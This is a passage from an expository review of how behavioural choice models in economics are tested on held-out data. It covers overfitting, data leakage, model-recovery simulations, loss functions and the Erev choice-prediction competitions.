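The test inflates these failure rates because it treats the first-half estimates as exact, although they rest on only 50 choices. If it allows one degree of freedom per parameter, then even in large samples about 27% of people whose behaviour had not changed would fail under expected utility, and about 35% under the two-parameter model. The observed rates are still roughly twice as high. Stahl's figures also imply that expected utility, refitted to the last 50 choices, gives them an average probability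 of 0.73, compared with 0.67 for the first 50. Either people had become more consistent or the later gambles were easier to predict. Hey and Orme also asked the same people the same 100 questions a week later, but Stahl left those answers out because the best-fitting parameters differed between the two sessions. Some change in behaviour is therefore likely.

To find out whether overfitting could produce the poor forecasts by itself, Stahl simulated people whose behaviour never changes. He took the expected-utility parameters that best fitted each of the 80 subjects' 100 choices and used them to generate artificial choices. He fitted all four models to between 25 and 200 of these choices and used the fitted models to forecast choices on 30 gambles from a different experiment. For each sample size he generated 16,000 sets of choices. He repeated the exercise with choices generated by a rank-dependent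 model. The table gives the log-likelihood of the rank-dependent forecast minus that of the expected-utility forecast, averaged over simulated people, so a negative number means that the expected-utility forecast was better.

| True process | Rank-dependent model fitted | 25 choices | 50 choices | 100 choices | 200 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Symmetric | −10.79 | −1.29 | −0.27 | −0.08 |
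| | Tversky–Kahneman | −8.25 | −1.20 | −0.27 | −0.09 |
| | Two-parameter | −18.76 | −3.56 | −0.66 | −0.21 |
| The rank-dependent model fitted | Symmetric | −6.41 | −0.13 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| | Tversky–Kahneman | −4.69 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| | Two-parameter | −13.18 | −1.70 | 0.62 | 1.05 |
| Either, with equal probability | Symmetric | −8.60 | −0.71 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| | Tversky–Kahneman | −6.48 | −0.58 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
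| | Two-parameter | −15.97 | −2.18 | −0.02 | 0.42 |

With 50 choices, the Tversky–Kahneman version of the rank-dependent model only ties with expected utility, and the two-parameter version does worse, even when the simulated people distort probabilities exactly as the model assumes. Fifty choices are too few to estimate the probability-weighting curve accurately. When expected utility is true, the correct value of Tversky and Kahneman's parameter is 1, and the typical error in estimating it from 50 choices is 0.93. That is more than twice the distance between 1 and Tversky and Kahneman's own median estimate of 0.61. With 200 choices, the typical error falls to 0.27.

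In Hey and Orme's data, the rank-dependent models trailed expected utility by 0.06, 0.93 and 1.36 points per person, scaled to 30 choices. For simulated people who follow expected utility and never change, they trailed by 1.29, 1.20 and 3.56 points after 50 choices. The gambles differ, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that overfitting alone is enough to explain why the richer models forecast worse. The real subjects may still have changed, as the refitted models suggest.

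Stahl writes that, if the two theories are equally likely to be true, always using expected utility beats always using a rank-dependent model at every sample size up to 200 choices, on both of his measures. His figures support this for his bounded measure but not for log-likelihood. On log-likelihood, the symmetric and Tversky–Kahneman models are ahead of expected utility at 100 choices, where the two-parameter model roughly ties with it, and all three are ahead at 200. His figures also imply that the Tversky–Kahneman model is worth using with 100 choices per person if it has at least a 30% chance of being true, and with 200 choices if it has at least a 10% chance. His advice to prefer expected utility below about 200 choices is therefore stricter than the log-likelihoods support, but following it loses little accuracy. At 200 choices, the two-parameter model's average advantage raises the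 probability it gives each choice by little more than 1%, whereas at 50 choices its average disadvantage lowers that probability by about 7%.

### A richer model for some people only

A forecaster can use different models for different people. Stahl also tried a rule that uses a rank-dependent model for a person only if it fits that person's first 50 choices significantly better than expected utility does, at the 5% level, and uses expected utility otherwise. Because the rule uses only training data, the last 50 choices remain a fair test.

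| Rank-dependent model | Used for everyone | Used only where it fits significantly better |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | −8.48 | +25.66 |
| Tversky–Kahneman | −124.41 | +34.85 |
| Two-parameter | −180.83 | −80.05 |

(Log-likelihood on the last 50 choices relative to expected utility for everyone. Positive is better.)

The rule separates people well with the Tversky–Kahneman model, which gains 35 points on the people the rule selects and would have lost 159 on the rest. This is some evidence that certain subjects really did distort probabilities, since the same rule still lost a little in the simulations at 50 choices. But the gain is only about half a percentage point in the average probability per choice, and using expected utility for everyone still did better on Stahl's bounded measure.

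For the two-parameter model, passing the significance test hardly helps identify the people whose later choices the model will predict. The model loses about 2.1 points per person among the 38 subjects who passed and 2.4 among the other 42.

### What to hold out

Stahl's split tests a specific claim, that utilities and weights estimated from a person's earlier choices predict the same person's later choices between new pairs of gambles with the same four prizes. It cannot show how well the model predicts anyone else, because each set of parameters belongs to one person. Nor could these models forecast a choice involving £15, for which they have no utility. Other splits test other claims:

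| What the modeller holds out | Claim under test | What the training and test data still share |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers to the same questions | The model has captured how often a person gives each answer | People and questions |
| Some gambles, for every person | A person's parameters carry over to new questions | People, and often prizes |
| Some people, with all their choices | The model describes others in the same population | Questions |
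| Whole games | The model of reasoning carries over to new payoffs | Often people |

How the data are split can change which model predicts better. Hess and van Cranenburgh (2025), in *Model fit vs prediction performance*, analysed 11,022 trips by 373 people, whose phones recorded whether they travelled by car, bus, rail, taxi, bicycle or on foot. They compared an ordinary logit model, in which everyone has the same tastes, with a mixed logit, which estimates how tastes vary across the population. The mixed logit's log-likelihood on the training data was 986 points higher. When they tested the models on people who were not in the training data, the mixed logit predicted worse, giving the chosen option an average probability of 0.739, against 0.778 for the ordinary logit. But when the forecasts could use a person's earlier trips, mixed models predicted better.

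They attribute this to people's consistency across repeated choices, not to overfitting. Suppose half the population picks option A 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The best forecast for a single choice by a stranger is 50%, which a model with no types would also give. Knowing about the types helps only with repeated choices. It gives a probability of 0.82 that a person will choose the same option twice, compared with 0.5 for a model that treats the two choices as independent. The usual likelihood for repeated choices is higher for a model that captures this consistency, which accounted for over 90% of the improvement in fit for every mixed model they tried, both on the travel data and in a survey of 2,147 people about vaccines. If the assumed distribution of tastes is wrong, matching people's consistency may also distort the estimated distribution, and the model then predicts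 strangers less well than the simpler model. So when an experimenter reports that allowing for individual differences greatly improves the fit, this does not show that it improves predictions for new people.

When a model is meant to predict the choices of new people, putting one person's choices in both the training and test data is a form of leakage. The problem is especially serious with travel diaries, which contain many near-duplicates, such as the same commute on Monday and Tuesday. *New perspectives on the performance of machine learning classifiers for mode-choice prediction* reports that when researchers split such diaries by trip, up to 96% of the test trips had a matching trip in the training data with the same mode of transport. This favours flexible models, which can memorise the repeated trips. In *New perspectives on the performance of machine learning classifiers*, Hillel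 kept all of a person's trips on one side of the split and found that flexible classifiers had only a slight advantage over logistic regression, much smaller than earlier studies had suggested. Laboratory data have the same weakness when subjects answer some questions more than once.

### Splitting by game

For models of strategic reasoning, the natural unit to hold out is the game. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, pooled ten published experiments, with 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices. They scored each model by ten-fold cross-validation, keeping all choices from a game in the same fold, and repeated this ten times with new divisions. In an earlier version of the work, they had divided the individual choices instead. Every game could then appear in both the training and the test data, so a model could score well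 by matching how people happened to play those particular games. They switched to splitting by game because it protects better against overfitting. The same person may still appear in both the training and the test data, so the scores measure how well a model predicts choices in new games by much the same pool of players.

Quantal level-k was the best of the five established models they compared on the pooled data. It has five parameters and combines a limited number of reasoning steps with the logit rule. They then varied its assumptions to produce 29 models, and recommended one with two parameters that predicted better than the original. In this model, each player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels rather than to the level just below. Part of its lead may be luck, because they used the same cross-validated scores to search among the variants and to evaluate them.

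The search also shows that fit to the training data is a poor guide to prediction, even with models this small. Wright and Leyton-Brown found that a model's rank on the training data matched its rank on the test data only 45% of the time, and that the two ranks differed by 1.5 places on average. One model with eight parameters ranked fifth on the training data and fourteenth on the test data.

However, the four models with the best average scores on held-out games had seven to ten parameters, more than the simplest models, although their scores also varied more from one split of the games to another. The pooled data provide well over a thousand choices per parameter, compared with 10 for Stahl's richest model, so a useful extra parameter is much more likely to improve held-out predictions despite the added risk of overfitting.

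### Models of giving that overfitted little

Breitmoser's conclusion in *Modeling choice and estimating utility in simple experimental games* (2012) seems to contradict Stahl's. He reanalysed an experiment in which 176 people each divided tokens between themselves and another person in eight versions of the task, which differed in the number of tokens and their value to each side. He sorted the versions into four pairs and tested models on each pair after fitting them to the other six versions.

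Some of his models were structural, meaning that they assume people maximise a utility function with some error. Others were regressions that predict the gift directly from the features of the task. All of them allowed for several types of people, each with its own parameters. Structural models with at least four types did not score significantly worse on the held-out versions (at the 1% level) than expected from the BIC penalty. The regressions overfitted heavily. A seven-type regression with interactions between the features fitted the whole sample about as well as a seven-type structural logit model, but its log-likelihood on the held-out versions was −4,272, compared with −3,113 for the logit model and −5,814 for random guessing. The regression failed because it had to extrapolate to new token values, and the gift that maximises utility does not change linearly with those values. A structural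 model can calculate the best gift at the new values from the utility function.

Breitmoser's results contradict Stahl's less than they seem to. Breitmoser's test allows for the decline that BIC predicts, so it detects only overfitting beyond what a model's parameter count would suggest. He also pooled people into types, which left about 40 choices for each parameter in his largest models. The data also contain less noise than choices between nearly equal gambles do. He estimated that about a quarter of the subjects behaved selfishly without error, and another one in seven equalised payoffs almost without error.

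One structural model was still more complex than it needed to be. It appeared to identify six types of giver in the full sample, but only four of them improved its predictions of the held-out versions. In a second experiment, 32 people decided how much to contribute to a shared fund under ten sets of conditions, and their choices were much noisier. A plain regression predicted these choices about as well as the best structural models did, although adding interactions to the regression made its predictions worse.

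### How often researchers test on unseen data

Tests like these are still unusual. Wright and Leyton-Brown searched papers citing the main models of strategic reasoning and found 24 that fitted or compared the models on one-shot games. Only seven assessed predictions on data not used for fitting.

Choice models in transport research guide decisions about roads and railways. *The overreliance on statistical goodness-of-fit and under-reliance on model validation* (Parady, Ory and Walker, 2020) examined peer-reviewed studies in the field published between 2014 and 2018. Of these, 92% reported goodness of fit, 18.1% reported validation performance, and 64.6% drew policy-relevant inferences, so most of the studies that drew such inferences did not report validation performance. There seems to be no newer count, but *Using machine learning metrics to provide deeper insights* (Muñoz, Hess and colleagues,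 2026) still describes log-likelihood and measures derived from it as the field's usual way of judging models.

The habit follows from what choice modellers want from a model. Van Cranenburgh, Wang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Choice modelling in the age of machine learning* that a modeller who starts from a theory picks the best of several competing models and then treats it as the true account of the data, because its parameters have a behavioural meaning only if the theory is correct. Machine learning researchers generally regard the true process as too complex to write down, and judge a model by how well it predicts unseen data. But a modeller who cares only about the parameters also needs the held-out test, because parameters fitted to noise do not measure people's tastes.

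The test can take little effort when the data already exist. In *Validation of a multi-modal transit route choice model using smartcard data*, Dixit, Cats and colleagues (2024) checked models of passengers' route choices against ticketing records. Accounting for overlap between routes improved the fit to the original period but did not clearly improve the predictions. Simplifying the model by replacing separate travel attributes for each mode of transport with generic ones made the predictions much worse.

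## Simulations in which the true model is known

A test on real choices can show which model predicts better. It cannot show how often the usual contests pick the right model, because nobody knows what process produced the choices. In a simulation, the researcher does know. The researcher chooses a model, sets its parameters and has a computer draw choices from it, then runs the usual contest on those choices and counts how often the true model wins. (Stahl's simulations asked which model forecasts better at a given sample size, which is a different question.)

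### Seven models of one-shot games

Healy and Park ran such a contest among seven models of how people play a game once, without feedback:

| Model | How a player chooses | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Level-k, single-counting | Makes the best reply to the level below; an error is always some other action | 3 |
| Level-k, double-counting | The same, but an "error" may land on the best reply by chance | 3 |
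| Cognitive hierarchy, single- and double-counting | Makes the best reply to a mixture of all lower levels, with the same two kinds of error | 4 each |
| Quantal level-k | Reasons one or two steps and follows the logit rule, with a separate precision for each level | 4 |
| Hierarchical quantal response | Reasons one to three steps and follows the logit rule, with one precision throughout | 2 |
| Quantal response equilibrium | Follows the logit rule and correctly expects others to do so | 1 |

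The level-k models also allow for a player who follows the Nash equilibrium, in which each player makes the best reply to the other.

For each model, Healy and Park simulated 3,000 players with randomly chosen parameters. Every player faced 12 games with three actions per side. In six of the games, equilibrium players take one action for certain, and in the other six they mix all three. Healy and Park picked a winning model for each player using only that player's 12 choices. To fit the models, they searched the same grid of parameter values used to generate the choices, so the true values were always among the candidates, which is never the case with real people.

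The table shows how often, in percent, the true model won outright. The last column shows how often it tied for first place under leave-one-out cross-validation.

| True model | Leave-one-out | Fit on six games, test on six | BIC | AIC | Tied, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-k, double-counting | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 93.0 |
| Level-k, single-counting | 44.9 | 35.2 | 57.6 | 59.1 | 23.1 |
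| Cognitive hierarchy, double-counting | 3.7 | 8.2 | 12.1 | 14.1 | 71.2 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, single-counting | 15.1 | 10.4 | 31.3 | 36.0 | 20.7 |
| Quantal level-k | 1.7 | 2.3 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 84.9 |
| Hierarchical quantal response | 2.4 | 1.5 | 92.5 | 92.9 | 84.9 |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 19.1 | 44.5 | 94.3 | 92.1 | 0.0 |

Picking a model at random would select the true one 14% of the time. If tied models share the credit equally, leave-one-out cross-validation selects the true model for 25% of players on average, the half-and-half split for 27%, BIC for 44% and AIC for 45%.

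### Models that make identical predictions

Most ties arise because several models can describe the same player perfectly. If a level-2 player makes no errors in 12 games, both level-k models fit best with an error rate of zero and give every choice a probability of 1. The cognitive hierarchy models can do the same if nearly all lower-level players are at level 1, and the two logit models with limited reasoning can do so if their precision is high. A criterion can separate six models that all give the data a probability of 1 only by counting their parameters.

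AIC and BIC favor models with fewer parameters, so they award most of these ties to hierarchical quantal response, which has only two. Its 92.5% success rate under BIC is therefore less impressive than it looks. It also won for 95.1% of players when double-counting level-k was the true model, and for 89.0% when quantal level-k was. Only 24% of the simulated players for whom it was BIC's sole winner had followed it. The corresponding figure for quantal response equilibrium is 76%, so a win for that model is much better evidence that the player followed it.

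Smaller payoffs should make the models easier to tell apart, because they make the logit rule noisier and the models differ mainly in how they treat noise. When Healy and Park divided all payoffs by 100, ties became less common, but the rate of outright wins under leave-one-out cross-validation rose only to 5.9% for quantal level-k and fell from 44.9% to 27.4% for single-counting level-k.

Comparing only two dissimilar models worked much better. They matched each of the six limited-reasoning models against quantal response equilibrium, taking each side in turn as the truth. The table shows how often, in percent, the true model won:

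| Limited-reasoning model in the pair | It is true: leave-one-out | It is true: BIC | Quantal response equilibrium is true: leave-one-out | Quantal response equilibrium is true: BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-k, double-counting | 95.1 | 97.5 | 24.3 | 98.6 |
| Level-k, single-counting | 76.4 | 93.1 | 48.9 | 97.7 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, double-counting | 77.5 | 92.2 | 96.2 | 98.4 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, single-counting | 45.7 | 76.7 | 96.8 | 97.6 |
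| Quantal level-k | 89.3 | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.9 |
| Hierarchical quantal response | 89.7 | 94.0 | 93.4 | 97.1 |

In three of these contests, cross-validation picked the wrong model more often than the right one.

### How one error can eliminate the true model

The most common cause is an infinite penalty. For example, a simplified level-2 player chooses the best reply 90% of the time and each of the other two actions 5% of the time. In five games, the player makes four best replies and one error. The rival model picks among the three actions at random.

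Leave-one-out cross-validation of the true model goes as follows:

1. Hold out one of the four best replies. The other four games contain one error, so the fitted error rate is 1/4. The held-out choice gets a probability of 0.75, for a log-likelihood of −0.29.
2. Do the same for the other three best replies, with the same result.
3. Hold out the error. The other four games contain no errors, so the fitted error rate is zero. The held-out choice gets a probability of zero, for a log-likelihood of minus infinity.

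The true model's total is minus infinity, so the random model wins with 5 ln(1/3), or −5.49. The true model would have scored −3.42 with its true parameters. AIC and BIC correctly favor the true model because they are calculated with an error rate of 1/5, estimated from all five choices. The true model has a BIC of 8.0 and an AIC of 8.4, compared with 11.0 on both for the random model.

The penalty occurs when there is exactly one error. If there are two or more, at least one always remains in the training data, so the fitted error rate stays above zero. A player with a true error rate of 10% has a 38% chance of making exactly one error in 12 games.

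If a player instead errs in all 11 training games, the fitted error rate is 1, and a best reply in the twelfth game has a probability of zero. In the single-counting models, a zero probability can also arise when every error in the training games was the second-best action. The best-fitting precision is then infinite, and the third-best action has a probability of zero.

Single-counting cognitive hierarchy did worst, losing to quantal response equilibrium for 1,605 of the 3,000 simulated players who followed it. Infinite penalties accounted for 84.5% of those losses. The model's extra parameter gives a level-2 player six possible patterns of best replies across the 12 games, whereas level-k allows only one, so there is a greater chance that one of them fits 11 games perfectly.

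This is partly a fault of maximum likelihood rather than of held-out testing. Four choices without an error are poor evidence that a person never errs, so the fitted model's prediction is reckless. If the modeller instead treats every error rate as equally likely beforehand and averages over them, the predicted chance of an error after four best replies is 1/6. The true model's cross-validated score is then −4.11, which beats the random model. Healy and Park mention penalties on extreme parameter values as a possible remedy. They reject setting a minimum error rate, because the choice of minimum would be arbitrary and many researchers are especially interested in players who follow a rule exactly.

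Infinite penalties are mainly a problem when each fit uses few choices. Wright and Leyton-Brown pooled thousands of choices from many people, and no model of limited reasoning would fit such data without error.

### Two failures without infinite penalties

The other two anomalies arise when quantal response equilibrium is the true model and is compared with a level-k model. The payoffs are large enough that players who follow quantal response equilibrium often play as Nash equilibrium predicts, and the Nash type in the level-k models can match this exactly. Quantal response equilibrium with a high precision could match it too. But in the games with mixed equilibria, a player sometimes takes an action that has a low equilibrium probability. Lowering the precision makes that action more likely, so the fitted precision is too low. It was 1 or less for 85.8% of players. The fitted model then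 predicts too many errors in the games where one action is clearly best, and level-k predicts the held-out choices better.

Double-counting level-k has a further advantage over quantal response equilibrium. In a mixed equilibrium all three actions have the same expected payoff, so when a player makes an error, double-counting level-k gives each action a probability of 1/3. One of the 12 games has equilibrium probabilities of 0.53, 0.17 and 0.30. If the fitted error rate is 0.3, the model gives the second action a probability of 0.7 × 0.17 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.22, while quantal response equilibrium stays close to 0.17. The conditions for this advantage held for 74% of players in at least one of the 12 rounds of cross-validation.

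With only 11 choices to fit, a false model can predict better than a true one. A researcher may do well to use level-k here to forecast the next choice, but would be wrong to read the result as evidence about how the player thinks.

Choosing games that better separate the models reduced these problems but did not remove them. Healy and Park generated 1,000 random games and, for each pair of models, kept the 12 on which the models' predictions differed most. For players who followed single-counting cognitive hierarchy, that model now beat quantal response equilibrium 75% of the time under leave-one-out cross-validation. Quantal response equilibrium still won only about 52% of the time against either level-k model. Repeating the single best game 12 times gave similar results.

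More data can make cross-validation less accurate. When quantal response equilibrium was the true model, cross-validation favored it over the level-k models more often with four games than with twelve. With four games, 73% of the cases in which it was favored over double-counting level-k were due to infinite penalties on the level-k model, and these penalties became rarer as games were added. Adding games always made BIC more accurate.

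### Where AIC and BIC go wrong

BIC's advantage over cross-validation carried over only partly to two-person guessing games, in which each player names a number and earns more the closer it is to a given multiple of the other's number. Healy and Park simulated 12 such games, first allowing any whole number in ranges 200 to 800 wide and then only multiples of ten. When cognitive hierarchy was the true model, BIC's success rate against quantal response equilibrium was lower on the finer scale (87.4% compared with 92.5% for the double-counting version, and 87.1% compared with 91.7% for the single-counting one), even though a finer scale should make models easier to tell apart. Cross-validation did not do significantly worse on the finer scale for any model. On that scale it was also better than BIC at recognising quantal level-k (76.0% compared with 65.8%) and hierarchical quantal response (72.5%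 compared with 69.3%).

Healy and Park suspect that the fixed penalty is the cause. A model is much less likely to match a choice among hundreds of numbers by accident than a choice among three actions, so each extra parameter carries less risk of overfitting with hundreds of numbers and should probably be penalized less. AIC and BIC apply the same penalty in both cases. Cross-validation has no fixed penalty, and an extra parameter lowers a model's score only as much as it worsens the held-out predictions.

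Because no criterion was reliable throughout, they advise researchers to simulate the model comparison with their own games, models and sample size before running it on real data. The simulation can show which models tie, how often infinite penalties decide the result and whether AIC or BIC favours one model regardless of which is true. Researchers can then change the games or drop a model.

### Simulations of individual choice and of learning

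Economists had found similar problems much earlier. In *Discriminating between Preference Functionals*, a reprint of a 1994 article, Carbone and Hey (2018) simulated people ranking a whole set of gambles, then estimated expected utility and its generalisations by maximum likelihood. Several of the more popular generalisations were very difficult to tell apart, and the method was rather poor at identifying expected utility when it was true. Healy and Park, summarising the article, agree that the generalisations are hard to distinguish from one another, but write that other theories were rarely selected when expected utility was true. An experimenter who rejects expected utility may therefore still have little idea which theory should replace it.

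Models of learning, which describe how players adjust over repeated rounds, are no easier to identify. *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning* (Salmon, 2001) tested four statistical approaches on simulated players, and all four had difficulty telling which learning rule had produced the data. *Recoverability of Parameters from Learning Models* (James and Reagle, 2013) simulated bidders who learn over 50 rounds to find out why. In one bidding procedure, bidders who learned only from the payoffs they received usually ended up with choice probabilities that were statistically indistinguishable from those of bidders who also considered what other bids would have earned. Conversely, bidders with identical parameters often ended up with significantly different probabilities because they had experienced different random events.

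Ichimura and Bracht (2001), in *Estimation of Learning Models on Experimental Game Data*, simulated a simple two-action game and found that maximum likelihood estimates a learning model well at the usual sample sizes, provided there are enough players. Adding rounds does not make up for having too few players, because the effect of players' initial inclinations fades, so later rounds provide little information about them. They estimated the parameters of a general model, which is somewhat easier than deciding between rival models.

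### Scores that cannot reach minus infinity

Another answer to the infinite penalty is to stop scoring models by log-likelihood. d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues (2023), in *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models*, set out five requirements, or axioms, for a loss function, which is a score where lower is better:

| Axiom | What it requires | A common score that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Sample Pareto-alignment | Moving some predicted probabilities towards the observed frequencies, and none away, lowers the loss | Log-likelihood |
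| Distributional Pareto-alignment | The same for the expected loss, when predictions move towards the true probabilities | Mean absolute error |
| Empirical distribution sufficiency | The loss depends only on the observed frequencies, not on the number or order of observations | Log-likelihood, which doubles if the same data appear twice |
| Counterfactual Pareto-regularity | If the data move towards a fixed prediction, the loss falls | Brier score |
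| Zero minimum | A perfect match scores zero | Brier score |

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and each individual choice. Suppose a model predicts that 60% of people will defect and 40% will cooperate. If exactly 60% defect, the Brier score is 0.48. If 90% defect, the score improves to 0.36, even though the prediction was wrong.

d'Eon and colleagues prove that a whole family of loss functions satisfies all five axioms. The only member in common use is the squared error between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies:

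loss = Σ (predicted probability − observed frequency)², summing over the options

In one of their examples, people choose three options with frequencies of 0.01, 0.19 and 0.80. One model predicts 0, 0.2 and 0.8, and another predicts 0, 1 and 0. Both have a log-likelihood of minus infinity, because each assigns zero probability to an option that somebody chose, but their squared errors are 0.0002 and 1.30. Switching to squared error also puts the true model ahead of the random model in the five-game example above. Their losses, summed over the held-out choices, are 2.38 and 3.33.

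That example has only one choice per game, whereas d'Eon and colleagues assume several observations of each situation. With single choices, squared error is the same as the Brier score. This does not affect which model is selected, because the two measures always rank models identically on the same data. But Healy and Park did not try squared error, so it is unclear how much it would raise their recovery rates. It would not remove the bias in the fitted precision that puts quantal response equilibrium at a disadvantage.

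Giving up log-likelihood also has drawbacks. If one of the candidate models is true, the likelihood contains all the information in the data about which one it is. d'Eon and colleagues accept this but reply that simple, interpretable models are almost never exactly true. Ichimura and Bracht point out that fitting by squared error is less efficient than maximum likelihood when the model is correct, and that the loss of efficiency grows as the choice probabilities vary more. This matters less when squared error is used only for evaluation, and d'Eon and colleagues do not object to fitting by likelihood.

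Squared error also barely penalizes errors in predicting rare choices. Suppose 10 people in 1,000 choose an option, and one model gives it a probability of 0.01 and another 0.0001. With two options, the second model's squared error is only 0.0002, about the same as for predicting 51% when the true figure is 50%. Its log-likelihood, however, is 36 points lower than the first model's. Log-likelihood is therefore better for studying rare but serious mistakes, provided the fitting method avoids zero probabilities.

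### When none of the candidates is true

In all of these model-selection comparisons, one of the candidate models generated the data. Healy and Park think their recovery rates are probably an upper limit, because a criterion that fails to select the true model when it is among the candidates is unlikely to select the best approximation when it is not. This is plausible but unproven. Approximations might differ more from one another than Healy and Park's seven models do, which would make them easier to rank.

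Real players may not follow any single model. Salmon (2004), in *Evidence for Learning to Learn Behavior in Normal Form Games*, reports experimental support for the idea that people change their decision rule as they play. Fit statistics may not reveal that a model is incomplete. Nassar and Gold (2013), in *A Healthy Fear of the Unknown*, fitted common learning models to simulated behaviour that the models described incompletely, and the fits could still pass many standard tests.

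A researcher can also simulate players who switch rules or who follow a rule that is not among the candidate models. None of the candidates is then the true model, so the researcher needs another way to compare them, such as how well each predicts new choices by the same simulated players.

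## Prediction competitions and large choice datasets

A prediction competition is a held-out test in which the modellers never have the test data. The organisers run an experiment and publish the choice problems along with people's answers. Researchers fit whatever models they like and submit the finished models by a deadline. The organisers then score every entry on other problems, which they gave to people separately, keeping the results back.

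This prevents two kinds of leakage that are possible when a modeller splits an old dataset: revising a model after seeing its test score, and using a model that a theorist shaped years earlier to fit the test answers. Part of the winner's lead may still be due to luck.

### The competitions of 2010, 2015 and 2018

Ido Erev, a behavioural scientist at the Technion in Israel, and colleagues published the results of the first of these competitions in 2010. Entrants received 60 problems, each a choice between a risky and a safe option, and had to predict the share of people who would take the risk. In one contest, people read the amounts and probabilities ("description"). In another, they learned about the options by clicking buttons that drew sample outcomes, as often as they liked, before choosing ("experience"). Sifar and Srivastava, in *Over-precise predictions cannot identify good choice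 models*, collect the published scores:

| Contest | Model | Correlation, published problems | Correlation, test problems | Mean squared error, published problems | Mean squared error, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Prospect theory (baseline) | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Description | Logistic regression (winner) | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.0099 | 0.012 |
| Experience | Small samples (baseline) | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.017 | 0.0244 |
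| Experience | Mixture of four rules (winner) | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.0099 | 0.0187 |

The winner of the description contest was a regression on the payoffs, the probabilities and the difference in expected value. The prospect theory baseline predicted the majority's choice on slightly more of the test problems (93%, against 90%), but its squared error was over six times as large. It predicts that everyone takes the gamble with the higher prospect theory value. If 70% of people do so, it is right about the majority but has a squared error of 0.3², or 0.09.

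In the experience contest, the baseline assumes that a person draws between one and nine outcomes from each option and picks the option with the better average. The winner mixed two versions of this rule with two theories from the literature. Its squared error was 42% below the baseline's on the published problems but only 23% below on the test problems, where the difference was not statistically significant. The baseline's error also rose on the test problems, so they may have been harder to predict, but the winner's percentage advantage still fell by about half.

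The 2015 competition set a harder task. *Behavior-Based Machine-Learning* (Noti, Levi and colleagues, 2016) explains that a model had to reproduce 14 classic choice biases and also predict choices under risk and under ambiguity, where people do not know some of the probabilities. People chose between the same two options repeatedly. The organisers supplied a baseline called BEAST ("best estimate and sampling tools"), which has neither a utility function nor a weighting function. According to *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, BEAST simulates 4,000 people. Each simulated person adds up three numbers: the difference between the options' expected values, the average difference in a small mental sample of outcomes, and random noise. If the total is positive, the simulated person chooses the first option.

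The biases come from the sampling. For each draw, a simulated person uses one of four tools, and applies the same tool to both options. Take the choice between a 5% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $10. The expected values are equal, so the samples decide:

- Drawing outcomes with their true probabilities usually favours the $10 gamble.
- Treating all outcomes as equally likely favours the $100 gamble.
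- Noting only whether an outcome is a gain or a loss favours the $10 gamble, which pays something more often.
- Looking only at the worst outcome favours neither, since both gambles can pay nothing.

The winning entry was a minor variant of BEAST, with statistically the same accuracy. Variants of prospect theory, which had dominated research on risky choice for decades, did less well. *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations* notes that the organisers had made sure to include problems that produce the regularities prospect theory captures, so a lack of such problems does not explain its poorer performance. The article argues that researchers can rely on a narrow set of assumptions for decades, and that an open competition gives other assumptions a chance.

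The 2018 competition is the most fully documented, in Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*. Entrants could train their models on 210 problems, 150 of them from 2015. The organisers tested the models on 60 new problems, which they published with their results only after the deadline. Forty-six teams registered and 20 submitted a model. In a survey afterwards, entrants reported spending an average of 66 hours on development.

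The organisers scored entries by squared error and converted the result into an "equivalent number of observations", the number of people whose average choice would predict the next person's choice as well as the model does. If a population is evenly divided between two options, the share choosing one option in a sample of 25 people differs from the true share by an average squared error of 0.01. A model with the same error therefore has an equivalent number of observations of 25.

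The winner predicted choices as accurately as the average choices of 23.7 people would. It used gradient boosting, an algorithm that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. Its inputs included BEAST's predictions and 13 hand-made features representing BEAST's mechanisms. The runner-up, a purely behavioural model built on BEAST, scored 22.7 on the same measure. The only entry that used no behavioural theory scored 15.2 and came sixteenth. The 60 test problems were too few to settle the order at the top, since 14 entries did not predict significantly worse than the winner.

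### How older theories fared

The older theories concern people who read a description and get no feedback, so Plonsky and colleagues tested these theories separately on problems of that kind. They fitted each theory to 182 training problems and scored it on 48 test problems. They then gave each theory's predictions and the features of the problems to a standard machine learning algorithm, and scored the algorithm's predictions.

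| Theory | Squared error alone | Worth in people | Squared error as an input to machine learning | Worth in people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 0.0100 | 15.2 | 0.0092 | 16.8 |
| Prospect theory with noise | 0.0198 | 7.2 | 0.0190 | 7.6 |
| Decision by sampling | 0.0434 | 3.2 | 0.0311 | 4.5 |
| Prospect theory without noise | 0.1406 | 1.0 | 0.0232 | 6.1 |
| Priority heuristic | 0.2378 | 0.6 | 0.0375 | 3.7 |

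The two theories with the largest errors make all-or-nothing predictions, which are penalized heavily under squared error. The priority heuristic, a rule that compares gambles on one feature at a time, had an error of 0.2378. Predicting 50% for every problem gives an error of at most 0.25, and much less unless people are nearly unanimous. Adding a noise rule removed most of prospect theory's deficit, but its error was still twice that of BEAST.

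BEAST had some advantages. Its parameters came from a larger set of training data, which included choices with feedback and under ambiguity. Its developers were also among the organisers, and all 270 problems came from a single space that they had defined for the competitions. The test therefore showed how well BEAST predicted new choices in a familiar kind of problem.

### What changes with ten thousand problems

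Datasets of a few dozen or a few hundred problems are too small to train a neural network from scratch. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) therefore collected a far larger set online for *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. The full dataset, choices13k, has 13,006 problems, of which they analysed 9,831. They trained each model on up to about 9,000 problems, tested it on about 1,000 others, and averaged the results over 50 such runs.

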